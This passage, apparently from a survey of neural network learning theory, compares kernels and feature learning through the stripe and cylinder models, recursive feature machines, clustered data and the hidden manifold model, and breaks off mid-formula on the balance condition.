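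Spectral gradient descent keeps the spike from dominating early in training. It treats the gradient of the first layer as a matrix and keeps its singular vectors, but sets all its nonzero singular values to one. The signal, the spike and the remaining directions then all grow equally fast at the start. The method is an idealized form of Muon, an optimizer for training large networks. Its bound is of order $\sqrt{d+\rho}$ steps, which is far smaller than the bound for ordinary gradient descent when $\rho$ is comparable to $d$. Ordinary gradient descent has the smaller bound when $\rho\log d$ is smaller than $\sqrt d$. Both bounds assume exact averages over unlimited data, so they do not cover sample complexity.

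A spike of this kind harms a kernel much less. It raises the total variance from $d$ to $d+\rho$, so for $\rho\le d$ it at most doubles the effective dimension for a target that depends on $u$.

In experiments with $d=300$, 100 neurons and batches of 5,000 examples, ordinary gradient descent failed to align with the signal within 1,000 steps when the spike was large and the step size was too large. Spectral gradient descent succeeded over a wider range of step sizes. In another experiment, the variances followed a power law and the signal lay among the directions of least variance. The network trained by ordinary gradient descent stayed almost perpendicular to the signal, while spectral gradient descent eventually aligned the network with it much better.

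## The stripe model: how training shrinks uninformative directions

A kernel needs fewer examples when the informative directions have more variance than the rest. Training can give a network a similar advantage even on isotropic data, by making its weights along the informative directions much larger than its other weights. *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues, 2021) estimates how large this difference becomes and how much faster it makes the test error fall.

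### Parallel boundaries in a fixed dimension

In the stripe model, the inputs have $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates with variance one. Each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ that depends only on the first coordinate, $x_1$. In the simulations, the label is $-1$ if $x_1$ lies between $-0.3$ and $1.185$ and $+1$ otherwise, so each class contains half of the inputs. Two parallel planes separate the classes, and the data has no gap around them. The target is a single-index model whose link function jumps at each plane. Error means the fraction of new inputs that a method misclassifies.

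The results on index models and spiked covariates give the sample complexity as a power of $d$ when $d$ and $n$ grow together. In the stripe model, $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows. The error then falls like $n^{-\beta}$, and the aim is to find the exponent $\beta$. Paccolat and colleagues consider this regime appropriate for common image datasets, which have tens of thousands of examples but intrinsic dimensions of only about 15 to 35.

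Whether $d$ grows or stays fixed as $n$ increases affects which part of the problem is hard. When $d$ grows, finding the informative direction can take almost all the examples, because a neuron's initial overlap with it shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. With $d=10$, this overlap is about 0.3 for any $n$, so the network finds the direction early, and more data mainly makes its estimate more precise. A kernel in ten dimensions also soon has enough examples for the low-degree monomials, since only 8,008 have degree 6 or less. The kernel's main difficulty is the jump in the label at the planes.

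### Three phases of training

The network has 10,000 ReLU neurons with biases. Its prediction $F$ is the change in its output since the start of training, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$. Training uses the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yF)$, which is zero once $F$ has the correct sign and a size of at least one. A large $\alpha$ gives lazy training. For feature learning, Paccolat and colleagues set $\alpha=10^{-6}$, so the weights must grow a lot before $F$ reaches size one. Very small initial weights have the same effect.

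In the first phase, compressing, $F$ is still close to zero and every example has the same influence. A neuron with first-layer weights $w$ and output weight $a$ then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt}\;\propto\;a\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{active}}y_i\,x_i,$$

where the sum includes only the examples that activate the neuron. The other neurons do not appear in this equation, so each neuron evolves independently.

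The component of the sum along $x_1$ is generally not zero, because the label depends on $x_1$. Once the neuron responds mainly to $x_1$, both its activation and the label depend almost only on $x_1$. The other coordinates are independent of both and have mean zero, so their averages would be zero with unlimited data. With $n$ examples, each average is a random number of order $1/\sqrt n$.

The output weight $a$ grows along with $w_1$, so both grow exponentially. The uninformative weights $w_\perp$ respond to the same growing $a$, but with a factor of $1/\sqrt n$. Apart from terms that grow more slowly,

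$$w_1\propto e^{t/\tau},\qquad w_\perp\propto\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,e^{t/\tau}.$$

The ratio $\Lambda$ of informative to uninformative weights therefore rises, then levels off at about $\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples this is about 100, ignoring constants, and doubling it requires four times as much data. The time to reach the plateau is proportional to $\log n$, and the length of the phase is proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$, so a larger training set requires a smaller $\alpha$ for the ratio to level off before the phase ends.

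During this phase the neurons also gather at a few positions. In a simulation with $d=2$ and 10,000 examples, the points where the neurons switch on moved towards three predicted positions on the $x_1$ axis. Neurons that no training example activated received no gradient and did not move.

The fitting phase begins when $F$ reaches size one on a substantial fraction of the examples. Those examples have zero loss, so they stop contributing to the gradient, starting with the ones furthest from the planes. The neurons' switching points move along the $x_1$ axis to fit the stripe. The gradient in the other coordinates still comes only from sampling fluctuations, so $\Lambda$ remains of order $\sqrt n$.

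In the final, overfitting phase, only a few examples still have positive loss, and random fluctuations dominate their sum in every coordinate. Paccolat and colleagues have no theory for this phase. In their simulations with $d=5$ and $d=10$, this phase changed $\Lambda$ little, and the largest value of $\Lambda$ during training also grew like $\sqrt n$.

Later work supports parts of this account. Boursier and Flammarion (2024) proved in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that, for neurons without biases, the sum in the first equation differs from its average over unlimited data by an amount of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$, for all neuron directions at once. In experiments on Gaussian data, *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) found the same order of events with stochastic gradient descent. The neurons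 first turned towards the target's directions while the loss barely changed, and then the loss fell rapidly.

### The exponent for lazy training

With the hinge loss, lazy training behaves much like a support vector classifier, a kernel method whose predictor depends only on the training inputs near the class boundary, called support vectors. Paccolat, Spigler and Wyart (2020), in *How isotropic kernels perform on simple invariants*, estimated the classifier's error with a scaling argument, which tracks powers of $n$ and ignores constants. The argument relates three quantities: the typical distance $\Delta$ of a support vector from the boundary, the distance $r$ between neighbouring support vectors, and the typical size $c$ of their coefficients.

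- A cylinder of height $\Delta$ and radius $r$ around a support vector contains about one other training input, so $n\Delta r^{d-1}\approx1$.
- The predictor has to change by about one across the band of support vectors. There are about $n\Delta$ of them, and each contributes about $c\Delta$ to the slope, so over a distance $\Delta$ the change is $nc\Delta^3\approx1$.
- Along the boundary, the predictor also varies by about one between neighbouring support vectors. The tangent kernel falls linearly with distance at short range, as the Laplace kernel does, so $cr\approx1$.

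Eliminating $c$ and $r$ gives $\Delta\approx n^{-d/(3d-2)}$. A method of this kind misclassifies only inputs inside the band, so its error is proportional to $\Delta$. The exponent for lazy training is therefore $d/(3d-2)$.

This exponent stays above one third however large $d$ is, so the kernel avoids the curse of dimensionality. This is because the hinge loss only requires the predictor to have the correct sign and a large enough magnitude at each training input, which a function much smoother than a step can satisfy. With the squared error, the predictor has to reproduce the jump, and Paccolat and colleagues (2020) expect the error to fall only like $n^{-1/d}$. At $d=10$, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

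They also studied kernel regression on random functions that depend on $m$ of the $d$ coordinates, and found that the exponent did not depend on $m$. In simulations on a three-dimensional sphere, the error fell at the same rate whether the target depended on one, two or three coordinates.

The stripe model result is for fixed $d$ and cannot be extended to growing $d$ by inserting a larger value. For a single plane, earlier work found that the error of similar kernel classifiers falls like $d/n$ when $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. That is an exponent of 1, whereas the fixed-$d$ exponent approaches one third as $d$ increases. Paccolat and colleagues (2020) note that the order in which $n$ and $d$ become large therefore matters.

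### The exponent for feature learning

A neuron's response depends on $x_\perp$, the uninformative part of the input, only through $\langle w_\perp,x_\perp\rangle$, so dividing $w_\perp$ by $\Lambda$ has the same effect as dividing $x_\perp$ by $\Lambda$. The trained network should therefore behave like a lazy network on data whose uninformative coordinates are $\Lambda$ times smaller.

Such a compression changes two of the three relations. It multiplies the density of training inputs near the boundary by $\Lambda^{d-1}$. It also brings the support vectors closer together, which multiplies each one's contribution to the slope by $\Lambda$. The relations become

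$$\Lambda^{d-1}n\Delta r^{d-1}\approx1,\qquad \Lambda nc\Delta^3\approx1,\qquad cr\approx1,$$

and their solution is

$$\Delta\approx\Lambda^{-2(d-1)/(3d-2)}\,n^{-d/(3d-2)}.$$

Setting $\Lambda=\sqrt n$ gives an error of order $n^{-(2d-1)/(3d-2)}$. The table below compares the two exponents and the factor by which $n$ must grow to halve the error.

| $d$ | Lazy exponent | Data to halve the error | Feature-learning exponent | Data to halve the error |
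|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 4.0 times | 0.750 | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 0.385 | 6.1 times | 0.692 | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 0.357 | 7.0 times | 0.679 | 2.8 times |
| Very large | 0.333 | 8.0 times | 0.667 | 2.8 times |

The difference grows as the error falls. At $d=10$, reducing the error tenfold takes about 630 times as much data with lazy training and about 30 times as much with feature learning. In simulations with $d=5$ and $d=10$, the measured errors were consistent with both exponents.

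### Compressing the data by hand

The second exponent assumes that feature learning helps mainly by compressing the uninformative directions, but training also changes the network in other ways, such as moving the neurons' switching points towards useful positions. To isolate the effect of compression, Paccolat and colleagues (2021) measured $\Lambda$ in trained networks at the end of the compressing phase, divided the uninformative coordinates of the original data by it, and trained a lazy network on the result. This lazy network's error closely matched that of feature learning in both dimensions, while lazy training on the original data did much worse. Compression by the measured amount is therefore enough to explain nearly all of feature learning's advantage in this model.

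A compression of $\sqrt n$ gives the informative coordinate $n$ times the variance of each of the other coordinates. In effect, training turns isotropic data into data with a large spike in variance along the informative direction.

The network's compression still does not reduce the problem to one dimension. A classifier that used only $x_1$ would have an error of order $1/n$, and by the formula above, the kernel reaches this error only when the compression $\Lambda$ is about $n$. With 10,000 examples, $\Lambda$ would need to be about 10,000, but the network's compression is only about 100. Paccolat and colleagues (2020) tested the formula with a support vector classifier on 1,000 examples, varying the compression over eight orders of magnitude. The predicted power law held over a broad range. At the largest compressions, the error no longer depended on $d$, as expected once the problem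 is one-dimensional.

### How the tangent kernel changes

The tangent kernel depends on the weights, so it changes as they do. At the start it treats all directions alike. If training could remove the uninformative weights completely, the kernel would take the form

$$K(x,x')=K_1(x_1,x_1')+K_2(x_1,x_1')\,\langle x_\perp,x_\perp'\rangle.$$

A kernel method with this kernel can fit any suitable function of $x_1$, but it can use the other coordinates only linearly, so it can no longer fit functions such as $x_2^2$ or $x_2x_3$. With a finite compression it can still fit them, but they have small weights in the kernel, so fitting them takes many examples.

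Paccolat and colleagues (2021) examined this change through the eigenvectors of the kernel's similarity matrix $K_n$. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the output patterns that a kernel method fits most easily. Before training, the first ten eigenvectors had little correlation with the labels. After training, the first alone accounted for most of the correlation. Shang and colleagues' definition of feature learning describes this kind of change. Paccolat and colleagues also found a similar change in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits.

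They also froze the tangent kernel at the end of training and used it to learn the task again from a fresh training set of the same size. It performed about as well as the network, and slightly better at the largest $n$. This shows that the final kernel contains most of what the network learned about the informative direction. But the procedure uses $2n$ examples in total, so the result does not make the frozen kernel more efficient than the network. At $d=10$, doubling the data would by itself lower the network's error by more than a third.

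The responses of the hidden neurons similarly come to depend almost entirely on $x_1$, so inputs that fill all $d$ dimensions lie close to a one-dimensional curve in the hidden layer. Because a low-dimensional target can produce a low-dimensional representation inside a network, such a representation is not evidence that the inputs were low-dimensional.

### The cylinder model

With $m$ informative coordinates, the same mechanism makes the weights in the other $d-m$ directions smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt n$. Paccolat and colleagues (2021) tested this with $d=3$ and $m=2$. The label is $+1$ if $x_1^2+x_2^2$ exceeds about 1.39 and $-1$ otherwise, so the boundary is a cylinder along the third axis.

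Compression helps less when the boundary is curved. The support vectors move closer together along the axis of the cylinder but remain spread around its circumference. Each one's contribution to the slope therefore stays about the same, and only the density of training inputs increases, by a factor of $\Lambda^{d-m}$. For $m\ge2$, the exponent for feature learning becomes

$$\frac{d+(d-m)/2}{3d-2},$$

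while the exponent for lazy training is still $d/(3d-2)$. For $d=10$ and $m=2$, the network's exponent is 0.5, compared with 0.679 for the stripe, and halving the error takes four times as much data. When $m=d$, as for a spherical boundary, there is nothing to compress and the two exponents are equal.

In simulations of the cylinder, the ratio of weights again grew like $\sqrt n$, and the errors were consistent with the predicted exponents of 3/7 for lazy training and 1/2 for feature learning. This is a weaker test than the stripe because the two exponents are close. Over a hundredfold increase in $n$, the predicted reductions in error differ by a factor of only 1.4.

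### Assumptions behind the exponents

Both exponents come from scaling arguments rather than proofs, and the evidence for them is simulations in a few dimensions. Petrini (2023), a co-author of the original work, describes them as tight in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, meaning that they predict the measured errors accurately and are not just upper bounds. For the support vector classifier, the simulations in higher dimensions had not fully reached the predicted power law at the available sample sizes. A narrow stripe also delays the power law, which begins only once the band of support vectors is thin compared with the stripe.

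A rigorous alternative exists for the logistic loss, another common classification loss. Geiger and colleagues note that its guarantees do not depend on the dimension, but hold only after far longer training than people use in practice. It also does not predict values of $\beta$.

The compression also depends on small initial weights. With $d=10$ and 1,000 examples, Paccolat and colleagues (2021) varied $\alpha$ from $10^{-16}$ to $10^8$. The error levelled off below that of lazy training when $\alpha$ was small, so the result does not require one exact scale, but the error rose to the lazy value when $\alpha$ was large. Even with small weights, a small fraction of the neurons in a very wide network can take arbitrarily long to align, according to *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024). *Compressive Sensing* (2026) adds that the dynamics become hard to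 predict once the outputs are no longer small, and that the theory for networks with more than two layers is largely missing.

Perhaps the most restrictive assumption is that the uninformative directions are the same for every input. This may be true of pixels in the corners of photographs, but not of rotations or small deformations, which move different images in different directions through pixel space. A single set of small weights cannot remove these variations. Petrini suspects that linear invariance is not the most important structure in real data, partly because fully connected networks often classify images better with lazy training.

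Feature learning can be harmful when the target has no such uninformative directions. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Cagnetta et al., 2022) shows that feature learning can concentrate the network on a few neuron directions, which makes the predictor less smooth. For very smooth targets on a high-dimensional sphere, Petrini reports an exponent of about 1 for feature learning and about 2 for lazy training, so the kernel needs fewer additional examples to halve its error.

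## Kernels that learn their own metric, and clustered data where networks still win

In the stripe model, a lazy network did about as well as one that learned features once Paccolat and colleagues had shrunk the uninformative coordinates of the data. The advantage of neural networks may therefore extend to any method that learns from the outputs which directions to shrink, including one that predicts with a kernel.

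### Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) built such a method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. It uses a Laplace kernel with an adjustable distance:

$$k_M(x,x')=\exp\big(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_M\big),\qquad \|x-x'\|_M^2=(x-x')^{\mathsf T}M(x-x').$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the range of the kernel, and the matrix $M$ determines how much each direction contributes to the distance. At the start $M$ is the identity, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

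1. Fit a predictor $\hat f$ to the training data by kernel regression with $k_M$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\hat f$ at every training input and average the outer products,
$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\hat f(x_i)\,\nabla\hat f(x_i)^{\mathsf T}.$$
3. Replace $M$ with $G$ and fit again.

The matrix $G$ is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). The average squared slope of the predictor along a unit vector $v$ is $v^{\mathsf T}Gv$, so the leading eigenvectors of $G$ are the directions in which the prediction changes most. In *xRFM*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) recommend at most about ten rounds and keep the predictor with the lowest error on held-out data.

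Suppose the inputs have three independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the target is $x_1^2$. The gradient, $(2x_1,0,0)$, averages to zero because positive and negative slopes cancel, but its average outer product has 4 in the first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. A first fit from limited data also has some spurious slope along $x_2$ and $x_3$. If the fit's average squared slopes are 3, 0.03 and 0.03, a difference in $x_1$ then counts ten times as much in the kernel's distance as an equal difference in $x_2$ or $x_3$, as if $x_1$ had 100 times the variance of the other coordinates. Inputs with similar $x_1$ become close neighbours even if their other coordinates differ, so the second fit has less spurious slope, and the next matrix shrinks $x_2$ and $x_3$ further.

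Each round is ordinary kernel regression, but after the first round the similarity function depends on the training outputs, so the monomial count for rotation-invariant kernels no longer applies.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that trained networks learn features in much the same way. If $W$ is the matrix of first-layer weights, then $W^{\mathsf T}W$ describes how strongly the layer responds to each input direction, and they conjecture that it is roughly proportional to the network's own AGOP. They prove this only in special cases, such as training one layer at a time. In four experiments on photographs of faces, the correlation between the two matrices was at least 0.97. On twelve such tasks, the leading eigenvectors of an RFM's matrix and a network's $W^{\mathsf T}W$ had a correlation above 0.99.

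On 121 tabular classification datasets, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the fixed Laplace kernel, 82.7% for the neural tangent kernel and 79.4% for neural networks. Learning the metric helped, but both fixed kernels already beat the networks, so these results cannot explain why networks outperform kernels on other data.

### Finding the subspace before predicting well

An RFM can improve on its first fit only if the gradients of that fit contain information about the hidden directions. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* shows that the gradients can contain this information even when the predictions are still far from accurate. With $n=d^{p+\delta}$ examples, where $0<\delta<1$, kernel ridge regression learns only the part of the target up to degree $p$. If this part already varies along every hidden direction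 of a multi-index model, the leading eigenvectors of the AGOP recover the hidden subspace, with an error that vanishes as $d$ grows.

One of the paper's test targets is $\mathrm{He}_1(z)+\mathrm{He}_4(z)/\sqrt{24}$ with $z=\langle u,x\rangle$, whose linear and fourth-degree parts have equal variance. The linear part is enough to reveal $u$, so recovery takes slightly more than $d$ examples, whereas a fixed kernel needs about $d^4$ to learn the whole target. For $d=100$, even $d^{1.5}$ is only 1,000, while $d^4$ is 100 million. In simulations with $d=100$, the first fit estimated the direction $u$ well but still had a large test error, and further rounds reduced both the direction error and the test error.

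The theorem assumes that every input coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, that the link function is a polynomial of fixed degree, and that the hidden directions are spread over many coordinates. Some form of the last condition is necessary because $x_1^2=1$ for such inputs, so any polynomial in $x_1$ alone reduces to a linear function. For a single direction $u$, it is enough that the largest squared coordinate of $u$ is somewhat below $d^{-1/2+\delta/4}$. Simulations with Gaussian inputs, and with directions concentrated on about four coordinates, suggest that the method also works outside these assumptions.

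The benefit depends on the target having an informative low-degree part. The pure cubic $\mathrm{He}_3(z)$ has none, so the theorem guarantees recovery only with more than $d^3$ examples, at which point the fixed kernel already predicts well. One-pass SGD needs about $d^2$ examples.

Less is known about later rounds. The paper proves that the first update stretches the hidden directions relative to the others by a factor that grows with $d$. This resembles the spiked covariates model, and the paper conjectures that the second fit therefore has a smaller effective dimension. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) follows the method through every round, but only for linear predictors. It shows that the learned matrix stays within order $\sqrt{d/n}$ of the one that unlimited data would give.

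### One metric for many clusters

An RFM applies the same matrix $M$ to every input, which is a drawback if the relevant directions differ between inputs. Beaglehole and colleagues give the example of a target that depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ when $x_0$ is positive and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. An RFM identifies all seven coordinates as relevant, but its metric cannot exclude the three that are irrelevant to a given input.

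Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* that this can put RFMs at a disadvantage to networks. Their data consists of $K$ equally likely clusters in $d=2K$ dimensions, where $K$ is a number and not a kernel. The first $K$ coordinates identify the cluster: in cluster $c$, $x_c=1$ and the others are zero. The last $K$ coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance one, and the output is

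$$y=g(x_{K+c}).$$

The function $g$ is the same in every cluster, and it is bounded, non-constant and has bounded slope. With $K=3$, for example, the input $(0,1,0,\;0.4,-1.2,0.7)$ belongs to the second cluster and has output $g(-1.2)$. Within a cluster the target is a single-index model, but over the whole dataset it depends on all $2K$ coordinates.

In cluster $c$, the gradient of the target points along coordinate $K+c$, so its outer product has one nonzero entry. The average over the clusters is

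$$G=\frac{\alpha}{K}\,\mathrm{diag}(\underbrace{0,\dots,0}_{K},\underbrace{1,\dots,1}_{K}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the average of $g'(z)^2$ for a standard Gaussian variable $z$. All $K$ predictive coordinates have the same weight, so this metric is no better than ordinary distance at picking out the relevant one.

The metric also discards the coordinates that identify the cluster. No inputs lie between the clusters, so Abedsoltan and colleagues set the slope along those coordinates to zero. Without them, the best possible prediction is the average of $g$ over all $K$ predictive coordinates. This leaves a fraction $1-1/K$ of the output's variance unexplained, which is half for $K=2$ and 96% for $K=25$.

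Adding a small multiple of the identity to $G$ restores the cluster coordinates, but the predictive coordinates still have equal weight. Within each cluster, the monomial count then applies with $K$ in place of $d$, so the kernel needs about $K^\ell$ examples to learn the degree-$\ell$ part of $g$. A bounded, nonconstant function cannot be a polynomial, so its Hermite expansion contains terms of arbitrarily high degree. If $n$ grows like any fixed power $K^A$, the kernel does not learn the terms of degree above $A$, and its error does not tend to zero.

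This lower bound holds for any ridge penalty, both for fixed rotation-invariant kernels and for an RFM that uses the target's exact AGOP. It does not cover an RFM that estimates the AGOP from data, because estimation errors break the symmetry between the predictive coordinates. Abedsoltan and colleagues note that this case would need a separate analysis.

### Neurons that specialize

A network does not have to use one metric for all inputs, because each neuron has its own weights. Abedsoltan and colleagues construct a suitable network from pairs of ReLU neurons,

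$$\sigma(qx_{K+c}-tx_c)-\sigma(qx_{K+c}-(t+1)x_c).$$

In cluster $c$, where $x_c=1$, the pair produces a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 as $qx_{K+c}$ goes from $t$ to $t+1$. In every other cluster $x_c=0$, so the two terms cancel. A sum of ramps with different $q$ and $t$ can approximate $g$ in one cluster without affecting the predictions in the others. For a given accuracy, the number of neurons is proportional to $K$.

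The theorem covers two-layer networks with about $K^{9/8}$ neurons whose squared weights add up to at most $2K^{9/8}$. The network in this class with the lowest training error on $K^7$ examples is consistent, meaning its expected test error tends to zero as $K$ grows. A number of examples polynomial in $K$ is therefore enough for this network but not for the RFM.

This separation holds in the limit of large $K$, and the gap may be small at any particular sample size. For $g(z)=\sin z$, the parts of degree 1, 3 and 5 carry 85%, 14% and 0.7% of the variance. The lower bound on the RFM's error is about 15% of the variance when $n$ is of order $K^2$, 0.7% when it is of order $K^3$, and about two millionths when it is of order $K^7$, the sample size in the network's guarantee. A steeper $g$ would leave more of the variance in high degrees. The network's bound is probably very loose, since $K^7$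 is already 6 billion for $K=25$.

### What gradient descent is known to do

The consistency theorem assumes that training finds the best network within the norm limit. In a separate theorem, Abedsoltan and colleagues show that neurons specialize early in training under gradient flow. In this theorem's setting, the clusters overlap because every coordinate has Gaussian noise of variance one around the cluster's mean. The link function is $\mathrm{He}_3(z)/\sqrt6$. Training uses unlimited data and starts with tiny first-layer weights and zero output weights.

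While the network's output is tiny, the neurons evolve almost independently, as in the first phase of the stripe model. Each neuron turns towards directions in which its response correlates more strongly with the output. For a weight vector of unit length, this correlation is proportional, apart from its sign, to

$$\sum_{c=1}^K b_c\,\varphi(b_c)\,\rho_c^3,$$

where $b_c$ and $\rho_c$ are the weights on coordinates $c$ and $K+c$, and $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density. Dividing the weights equally between two clusters makes each term about four times smaller, so the two terms together give only about half the correlation that a single cluster would. Almost every random start therefore leads to a neuron that responds to one cluster's pair of coordinates, with weights approaching 0.46 on the cluster coordinate and 0.89 on the predictive coordinate, up to sign.

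Each neuron is equally likely to choose any cluster, so 196 neurons are enough to cover all $K=25$ clusters with a probability of at least 99%. But the theorem does not show that training then learns $g$, or how many examples this would take. The theorem that separates networks from RFMs does not cover the cubic link function either, because that function is unbounded. The advantage of networks trained by gradient descent over RFMs on this data has therefore been observed in experiments but not yet proved.

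Gradient training can also fail on clustered data. In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) study targets in which each cluster has its own hidden direction and all clusters share one more. The shared direction raises the output in some clusters and lowers it in others, so its effects cancel in the average gradient. For one such target with an information exponent of at least 5, they prove that the neurons of an ordinary two-layer network never align with the shared direction, even with unlimited data.

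A mixture of experts, in which a router assigns inputs to several networks, can learn such targets from about $d^{k-1}$ examples, where $k$ is the information exponent within each cluster. In Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorems, each predictive direction belongs to only one cluster, so this cancellation does not occur.

### Experiments with trained networks

Abedsoltan and colleagues used Adam to train networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons, without giving them cluster labels. In the main experiment, inputs had $d=40$ coordinates. Twenty identified the cluster, and each cluster had its own random predictive direction in the other twenty. The link functions were quadratic and cubic Hermite polynomials, sine and hyperbolic tangent.

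They counted a neuron as specialized if its weight vector had a cosine of at least 0.9 with the plane spanned by one cluster's mean and predictive direction. The table shows results for $K=50$ and 500,000 examples. GELU is a smooth variant of the ReLU, and ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons multiply two functions of the input, one of which acts as a gate. Active neurons are those that account for 99.9% of the network's total weight, using a measure that combines first-layer and output weights.

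| Neuron type | Active neurons | Specialized, of active | Respond mostly to their own cluster, of specialized | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,332 | 22% | 99.5% | 0.030 |
| GELU | 502 | 75% | 65% | 0.027 |
| ReGLU | 399 | 75% | 99% | 0.011 |
| SwiGLU | 692 | 40% | 69% | 0.004 |

Almost no neurons with randomly oriented weights met the criterion, so the specialization is not due to chance. However, most active ReLU neurons were not specialized, and the share of specialized neurons did not predict the error. SwiGLU had by far the lowest error, about 0.5% of the output's variance, but a smaller share of specialized neurons than GELU or ReGLU.

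With one or two clusters, RFMs performed about as well as the networks and much better than a fixed Laplace kernel. With more clusters, the RFM's lead over the fixed kernel shrank, while the networks stayed ahead of both. The link functions were all hyperbolic tangents for one and two clusters, but included the harder Hermite polynomials for ten and fifty. This difference probably does not explain the RFM's decline, because separate RFMs trained on each true cluster, with the same link functions, had the lowest errors.

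The success of separate RFMs suggests that the obstacle is the single metric rather than the use of kernels. In another experiment, with $d=20$, Abedsoltan and colleagues grouped the inputs by which neurons of a trained ReLU network contributed most to the output, then fitted an RFM within each group. This required the number of clusters but not the cluster labels. The resulting predictor consistently beat a single RFM and came close to RFMs trained on the true clusters.

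Beaglehole and colleagues' method, xRFM, finds groups without a network. It fits a preliminary RFM, splits the data at the median along the leading eigenvector of the AGOP, and repeats this within each part before fitting the final RFMs. In their example with seven relevant coordinates, the first split was on $x_0$, and the RFMs on either side then found the right three coordinates. On a benchmark of 100 regression datasets, xRFM had the lowest overall error of 32 methods, including neural networks. It is less clear whether xRFM would find the $K$ clusters in Abedsoltan and colleagues' theorem, because the exact AGOP there has no single leading eigenvector, and a split along any of the predictive directions would divide every cluster between the two halves.

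## The hidden manifold model and its reduction to Gaussian variables

In most models where networks beat kernels, the inputs fill the ambient space and only the target is low-dimensional. In the hidden manifold model, the inputs also lie on a curved $m$-dimensional set, and the target depends only on an input's position within this set. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model and found that a small network learns from such inputs as if they were Gaussian.

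### How the model generates data

Each example starts from a vector $z$ of $m$ latent coordinates, which are independent standard Gaussians. A fixed $d\times m$ feature matrix $F$ turns them into $d$ numbers, and a nonlinear folding function $\psi$ then acts on each number separately:

$$u_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m F_{ir}z_r,\qquad x_i=\psi(u_i),\qquad i=1,\dots,d.$$

The rows of $F$ have squared length $m$, so every $u_i$ has variance one. The inputs would lie in a flat $m$-dimensional subspace without the folding function $\psi$, which bends this subspace into a curved set. Image generators work similarly but usually have many layers.

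A small two-layer network applied to the latent coordinates gives the correct output:

$$y=\sum_j v^*_j\,\sigma(h^*_j),\qquad h^*_j=\frac{\langle w^*_j,z\rangle}{\sqrt m}.$$

The target is therefore a multi-index model in $z$, but the learner receives only $x$ and $y$.

In the theory, $m$, $d$ and $n$ all grow while the ratios $m/d$ and $n/d$ stay fixed. This differs from the usual picture of data on a manifold, where $m$ is a small constant. Because $m$ grows and $n$ is only proportional to $d$, the curse of dimensionality rules out learning an arbitrary smooth target. Learning is possible because the target consists of a few neurons.

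### Gaussian equivalence

In a network with a fixed number $N$ of hidden neurons, neuron $k$ receives $h_k=\langle w_k,x\rangle/\sqrt d$. The prediction depends on the input only through the $h_k$, and the correct output depends on the latent coordinates only through the $h^*_j$. The $h^*_j$ are Gaussian by construction. Each $h_k$ is a sum of $d$ terms, any two of which are only weakly dependent because $u_i$ and $u_j$ typically have a correlation of about $1/\sqrt m$. Each $h_k$ is therefore approximately Gaussian, as in the central limit theorem. Gaussian equivalence is the stronger statement that all the $h_k$ and $h^*_j$ are jointly Gaussian in the limit. Their means and covariances then determine the test error.

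The folding function enters these means and covariances only through three coefficients. For a standard Gaussian variable $u$, they are

$$a=\mathbb{E}[\psi(u)],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}[u\,\psi(u)],\qquad c=\mathbb{E}[\psi(u)^2].$$

The coefficient $a$ is the mean of an input coordinate, $b$ measures the linear part of $\psi$, and $c$ is the mean square. If $u_i$ and $u_j$ have a small correlation $\varepsilon$, then $\psi(u_i)$ and $\psi(u_j)$ have covariance $b^2\varepsilon$, apart from terms of order $\varepsilon^2$. To this accuracy, only the linear part carries information from one coordinate to another, and the rest of $\psi$ behaves like independent noise. One can therefore replace each input by

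$$\tilde x=a\mathbf 1+\frac{b}{\sqrt m}Fz+\sqrt{c-a^2-b^2}\;\xi,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones and $\xi$ consists of $d$ independent standard Gaussians. The vectors $x$ and $\tilde x$ are not the same, but a small number of weighted sums of their coordinates have the same distribution. Two folding functions with the same $a$, $b$ and $c$ therefore give the same learning curve.

If $\psi(u)=\operatorname{sign}(u)$, every input coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, and $a=0$, $b=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $c=1$. About 64% of the variance of each coordinate is then a linear function of the latent coordinates, and the remaining 36% acts as noise, even though $z$ determines every sign exactly.

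Goldt, Mézard and colleagues omit the square root from the noise term in their version of this formula. For the sign function, this would give a noise variance of 0.13 and a total variance of 0.77 per coordinate, but the total should be one because each coordinate is always $\pm1$. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) includes the square root.

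### The balance condition

The sums $h_k$ are Gaussian only if the network's weights are not too closely tied to the feature matrix. The balance condition requires that

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d w_{ki}F_{ir}$$

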